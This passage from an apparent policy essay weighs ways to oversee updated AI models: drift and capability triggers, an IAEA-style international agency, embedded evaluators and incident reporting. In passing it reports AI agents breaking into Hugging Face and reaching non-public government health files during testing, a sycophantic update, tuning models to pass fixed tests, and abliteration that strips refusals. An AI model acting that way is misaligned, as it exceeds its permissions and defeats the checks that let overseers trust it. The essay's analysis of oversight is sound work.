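Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three measurable triggers, each with a duty in proportion to the change:

| Trigger | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A benchmark score moves by more than a set amount, refusals change significantly on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability appears | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a new legal classification |
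| Measured drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount | Updated documentation |
| Changed component | The provider edits the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the tools | An entry in a disclosure log by a deadline |

Under this system, the GPT-4o update would very likely have caused measurable drift, since users noticed the new tone within hours. OpenAI would have had to document the change, but that alone would not have stopped the release. The update might also have required a full re-evaluation because it improved the model's maths and science, but re-evaluation would have helped only if the tests measured flattery.

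Someone still has to choose the thresholds, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. Usama and Qadir found that even an unchanged model's conversational replies vary, so a drift threshold set too low would produce constant false alarms. A threshold high enough to ignore this variation could miss a small but harmful change, such as worse advice to people in a crisis.

Developers could also tune a model to answer the fixed prompts consistently while its behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret tests, but do not expect these measures to remove the problem.

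The triggers suit open-weight models poorly because the original developer does not control how other people modify them. Volunteers who upload a compressed copy of Qwen are unlikely to run a safety evaluation first, and Abraham and Bucknall leave open how their system could cover such volunteers.

### The developers' case against frequent re-evaluation

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to higher costs, more exposure to audits and less freedom to change their products. Large companies have less reason to complain about the cost of computing. OpenAI could easily afford to run a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3 every month, but a small company might struggle to run a dozen such tests for each update. Skilled testers are harder to find than computing power, and nobody could test every edit to a system prompt as thoroughly as testers examined Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

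A better argument is that evaluations would delay updates that fix something dangerous. If OpenAI had needed to finish a full evaluation before editing GPT-4o's system prompt, or xAI before disabling Grok, the harmful behaviour would have lasted longer. Evaluations would also delay a classifier that blocks a newly discovered jailbreak. Developers might also hold small security fixes for one large release to avoid paying for several evaluations.

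The three-trigger system partly meets this objection, because a company only has to log a change to a component, and the deadline for logging it could fall after the change. A fix that alters the weights enough to count as a change in capability would be harder to accommodate. Regulators could let a company release an urgent fix immediately and evaluate it within a few days. They could also waive the new evaluation when a company returns to a version it has already tested, as OpenAI did when it went back to the older GPT-4o.

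An emergency exception would need limits, since a company could describe an ordinary product update as a security fix. A regulator could ask the company to submit a short statement of the fault with the fix, and check afterwards whether the update changed anything else. The developers' objection is much weaker for updates like the April release, which was meant to improve the model's personality and could have waited a week.

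## An international AI agency: approving each model or overseeing it continuously

European and American laws apply only within their own borders, but a company can serve a hosted model to the whole world from one country. When the US government's order took Fable 5 offline, British and French users lost it too and had nowhere to appeal. Scientists, companies and governments have proposed an international agency for AI, but they disagree about what it should examine. It could check each version of a model, developers' practices, data centres, or national regulators. If it checked each version, it would have to keep up with every update, work it could leave to national regulators if it oversaw them instead.

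### What the agency would examine

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post on the company's website calling for an international authority like the IAEA. It would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could require audits, inspect systems, test them against safety standards and limit how widely a company deployed them. The three thought tracking computing power and energy use would help the authority find such projects. They did not say how often it would inspect systems, or whether an updated system would need a new inspection.

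*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the agency certify states instead of companies or models. The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and leaves the supervision itself to the state. Other countries can then penalise a state that falls short. The United States, for example, does not let airlines from such a state start new services to American airports. Under the proposal, certified states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips.

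Auditing regulators suits fast-changing software, because the agency can audit each one every few years while the regulator keeps up with the updates. But the system then depends on the regulators' judgement. The FAA was one of the world's most respected aviation authorities when it approved the original MCAS software, and it would almost certainly have passed an audit. Many countries also lack the staff. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites a UN official's figures that rich countries have about 500 teams to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so it does not address the military updates that worried Scharre and Lamberth.

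According to Fortune (2024), AI scientists called in a 2024 letter for a body to ensure that every state adopts a minimum set of measures, including a register of models, disclosure and "tripwires", which are signs of danger that require a response.

The most prominent recent proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), combines several of these ideas. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026. They ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They also ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability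 thresholds.

The Call does not say who would make the testing mandatory, or whether a new version of a tested model would need another test. The phrase "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors to a developer's offices or just publishing a method for national regulators to use.

| What the agency examines | Example | What happens when a developer updates a model |
|---|---|---|
| A model version | Testing before deployment | The new version needs a new test |
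| A developer's processes | Evaluators who work inside the company | Evaluators can look at the change as the company makes it |
| A computing site | Tracking of computing and energy use | Small updates leave little trace |
| A state's regulator | Certification of states | The national regulator deals with it |

### What followed the September call

Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds.

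Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But the US government had just made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it does accept some cooperation.

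Britain and France did sign the next statement, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl. Seven other states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, also signed it on 9 November. The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. The US Treasury secretary took part in the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States is not listed as a signatory.

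The Paris text is weaker than the Call on the question of an institution. Its signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, because the text gives nobody a right to inspect a company and sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

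dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that French president Emmanuel Macron has suggested denying market access to companies that don't accept the Paris principles. A government that adopted this rule would be using trade to enforce safety standards, much as Trager and colleagues proposed. Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

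He was speaking by video to a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wants the framework to include credible, independent oversight. But Mediafax reports that the summit was never meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The next steps are an informal meeting of the General Assembly on 15 December and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

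### How the IAEA decides when to inspect

Støre compared the institution he wants to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA's inspectors try to detect missing nuclear material early enough for other states to act before someone builds a bomb. So how often they need to check depends on how long it takes to turn the material into a weapon.

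The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* defines three terms. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should detect that a significant quantity has gone missing.

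| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Spent fuel is so radioactive that a state must extract the plutonium in a heavily shielded plant, and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. Both processes give inspectors more time.

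The goals do not guarantee timely detection. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in ten days, and an inspector who came once a month might arrive almost three weeks too late. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to cover some of the time between visits. An AI agency would not need perfect timing either, but it would need to know roughly how long a violation takes.

Software has no fixed conversion time. A copied model works as soon as somebody loads it onto suitable chips. GPT‑5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 nearly tripled when OpenAI enabled two settings, which required no training. DeepSeek's reasoning training took eight days on 512 chips, but might have taken about one day on ten times as many. Software also has no significant quantity, because someone with one copy of a dangerous model can make more. Researchers keep finding quicker ways to reach a given level of AI capability,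 whereas the chemistry of plutonium stays the same.

Training a very large model from scratch does take a predictable minimum time at a given site. If a developer achieved 30 per cent of Colossus 2's top speed of 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, would take:

10²⁶ / (0.3 × 2.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 150,000 seconds, or 42 hours

A run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations would take about 90 days, so an inspector could catch it with monthly visits. If a run were so short that catching it required daily visits, it would be more practical to install instruments that record the site's activity continuously.

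### How long a model would go unreviewed

Suppose a developer releases a new version every T days, and an agency needs R days to review each one while people are already using it. The current version is then unreviewed for a fraction R/T of the time. If R is greater than T, the developer replaces every version before its review is finished, so the current version is always unreviewed.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and finished its fifth major update 347 days later, so T was 347/5, or about 69 days.

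| Length of review | Share of time the current version is unreviewed |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 10% |
| 14 days | 20% |
| 30 days | 43% |
| 90 days | 100% |

Updates arrive at irregular intervals. If one version lasted 20 days and the next 118, the average would still be 69, but a 90-day review of the second version would finish 28 days before that version was replaced. The model in use would then be unreviewed for 80 per cent of the time instead of all of it. The average also doesn't show which versions do harm. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update after about five days, so even a one-week review would have finished too late.

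The agency could close the gap by making developers wait for approval. But every update would then arrive R days late, including any that fixed a fault. Suppose the review catches a share q of faulty versions, and the developer notices the others after they have been in use for d days. Without a waiting period, people use a faulty version for d days. With one, they use a faulty version only if the review misses it, but they use it for d + R days, because the fix has to wait for approval too. The waiting period reduces the average time people spend with a faulty version only if:

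(1 − q)(d + R) < d, which means q > R / (d + R)

For the sycophantic update, d was about 5, so a 30-day review would need to catch more than 30/35, or 86 per cent, of similar faults to be worth the delay. That is a lot to expect, given that OpenAI's own release tests did not measure sycophancy. For faults that take 25 days to notice, like the accidental cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time, the review would need to catch only 55 per cent.

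The result changes if the agency lets developers make urgent fixes or return to an approved version immediately. Developers then don't have to wait R days to correct a fault, so the review helps even if it catches only a few faults. Users would still wait a month for each improvement. The formula also counts all faults as equally bad, but a month's delay may be worth accepting to avoid a fault that could kill people.

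### Evaluators who stay

Scharre and Lamberth worried that a state could update its software after inspectors left, a problem that resident evaluators reduce by staying. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

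METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report, depended heavily on documents that Anthropic had prepared, although the reviewers could ask good questions. They had a version of the report with five passages that the public could not see, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

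Under the new arrangement, six METR employees get access similar to what Anthropic's own risk team has, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff can tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand. Other evaluators will get different levels of access, and some will need permission to publish.

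An evaluator inside the company might hear about a problem before release. If METR's staff had been working inside OpenAI in April 2025, for example, they could have read the Slack channel where employees discussed sycophancy. A regulator who received only the final test scores would have had no reason to worry. But the evaluators would still have needed some way to make OpenAI act on their concerns, since it had already overruled its own experts.

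The American inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a rival government and had rights under a treaty. METR has access because Anthropic chose it. Anthropic also wrote much of the arrangement, and no law appears to require the company to continue it. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, which helps, but they still depend on it for the information they need. A law giving evaluators a right of access would make them more independent.

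Funding is another difficulty. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" in a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a non-profit, but Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs as much in less than two days. An international agency would probably have to compete with AI companies for the same experts while paying government salaries.

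Embedded evaluators also create a security risk, because a group with deep access to several developers would attract spies and thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An international agency would face more suspicion. The US government, for example, might object to Chinese inspectors at OpenAI even if they never leaked anything.

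OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators will learn much less from working on site.

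### Reporting incidents and monitoring computing sites

An agency that first examined a model when the company wanted to release it would have missed several incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and one of OpenAI's agents reached non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics site. Biometric Update points out that these incidents happened in testing, before customers had the systems.

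The Paris Declaration covers this earlier period, as developers who signed it promised to have ways of shutting down models during training and internal use. The signatories also recognised the value of using a common classification for incidents and sharing early signs of serious harm. Guterres wants countries to report near misses too. Reporting across borders is useful because the company and the victim may be in different countries, as in the Australian case.

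Incident reporting costs much less than inspection and does not require an agency to approve anything. It may also be the easiest kind of oversight to agree on, given the deal between the United States and China. But it depends on companies noticing their own mistakes and admitting them. OpenAI did not mention the faulty version of o4-mini in its release notes until after withdrawing it. A reporting rule would need a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

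States would also have to respond faster. The Security Council met about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic update to users in two days. An institution that convened states whenever a model crossed a capability threshold would need a quicker procedure, or the authority to act before the states met.

An agency could also monitor the largest computing sites with instruments that detect when someone has started a very large training run. These instruments would not detect an edited system prompt or a better harness, so the agency would still need people who could examine the software. To check that the version in service is the one the evaluators tested, it could also use the hashes that CSET proposed.

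### States that refuse and models out of reach

An agency without American support would have no right to enter Anthropic's or OpenAI's offices. Its member countries could still require inspections of companies that sell in their markets, and the European Commission already has the power to test models sold in the EU. A company would probably accept inspections to keep hundreds of millions of customers, but it might withhold its best models from smaller countries that made the same demand. The requirement also wouldn't cover models that a government builds for its own armed forces.

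Open-weight models are even harder to oversee. The Paris Declaration commits developers to shutting down models "within their control", which excludes copies that other people have downloaded. It also acknowledges the danger of abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but includes no specific measure against it. Evaluators inside the original company could not see what people do with downloaded copies, and many of those people would never report an incident.

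Approval before release is therefore worth much more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Reviewers can catch dangerous faults before release, whereas a later fix may never reach most copies. Delaying release also does less harm, because leading open models are already a few months behind the best hosted ones. An agency could require approval only for open-weight models that might have dangerous capabilities, and exempt small or harmless ones. It would need China's cooperation, since Chinese companies now make many of the most popular open-weight models.
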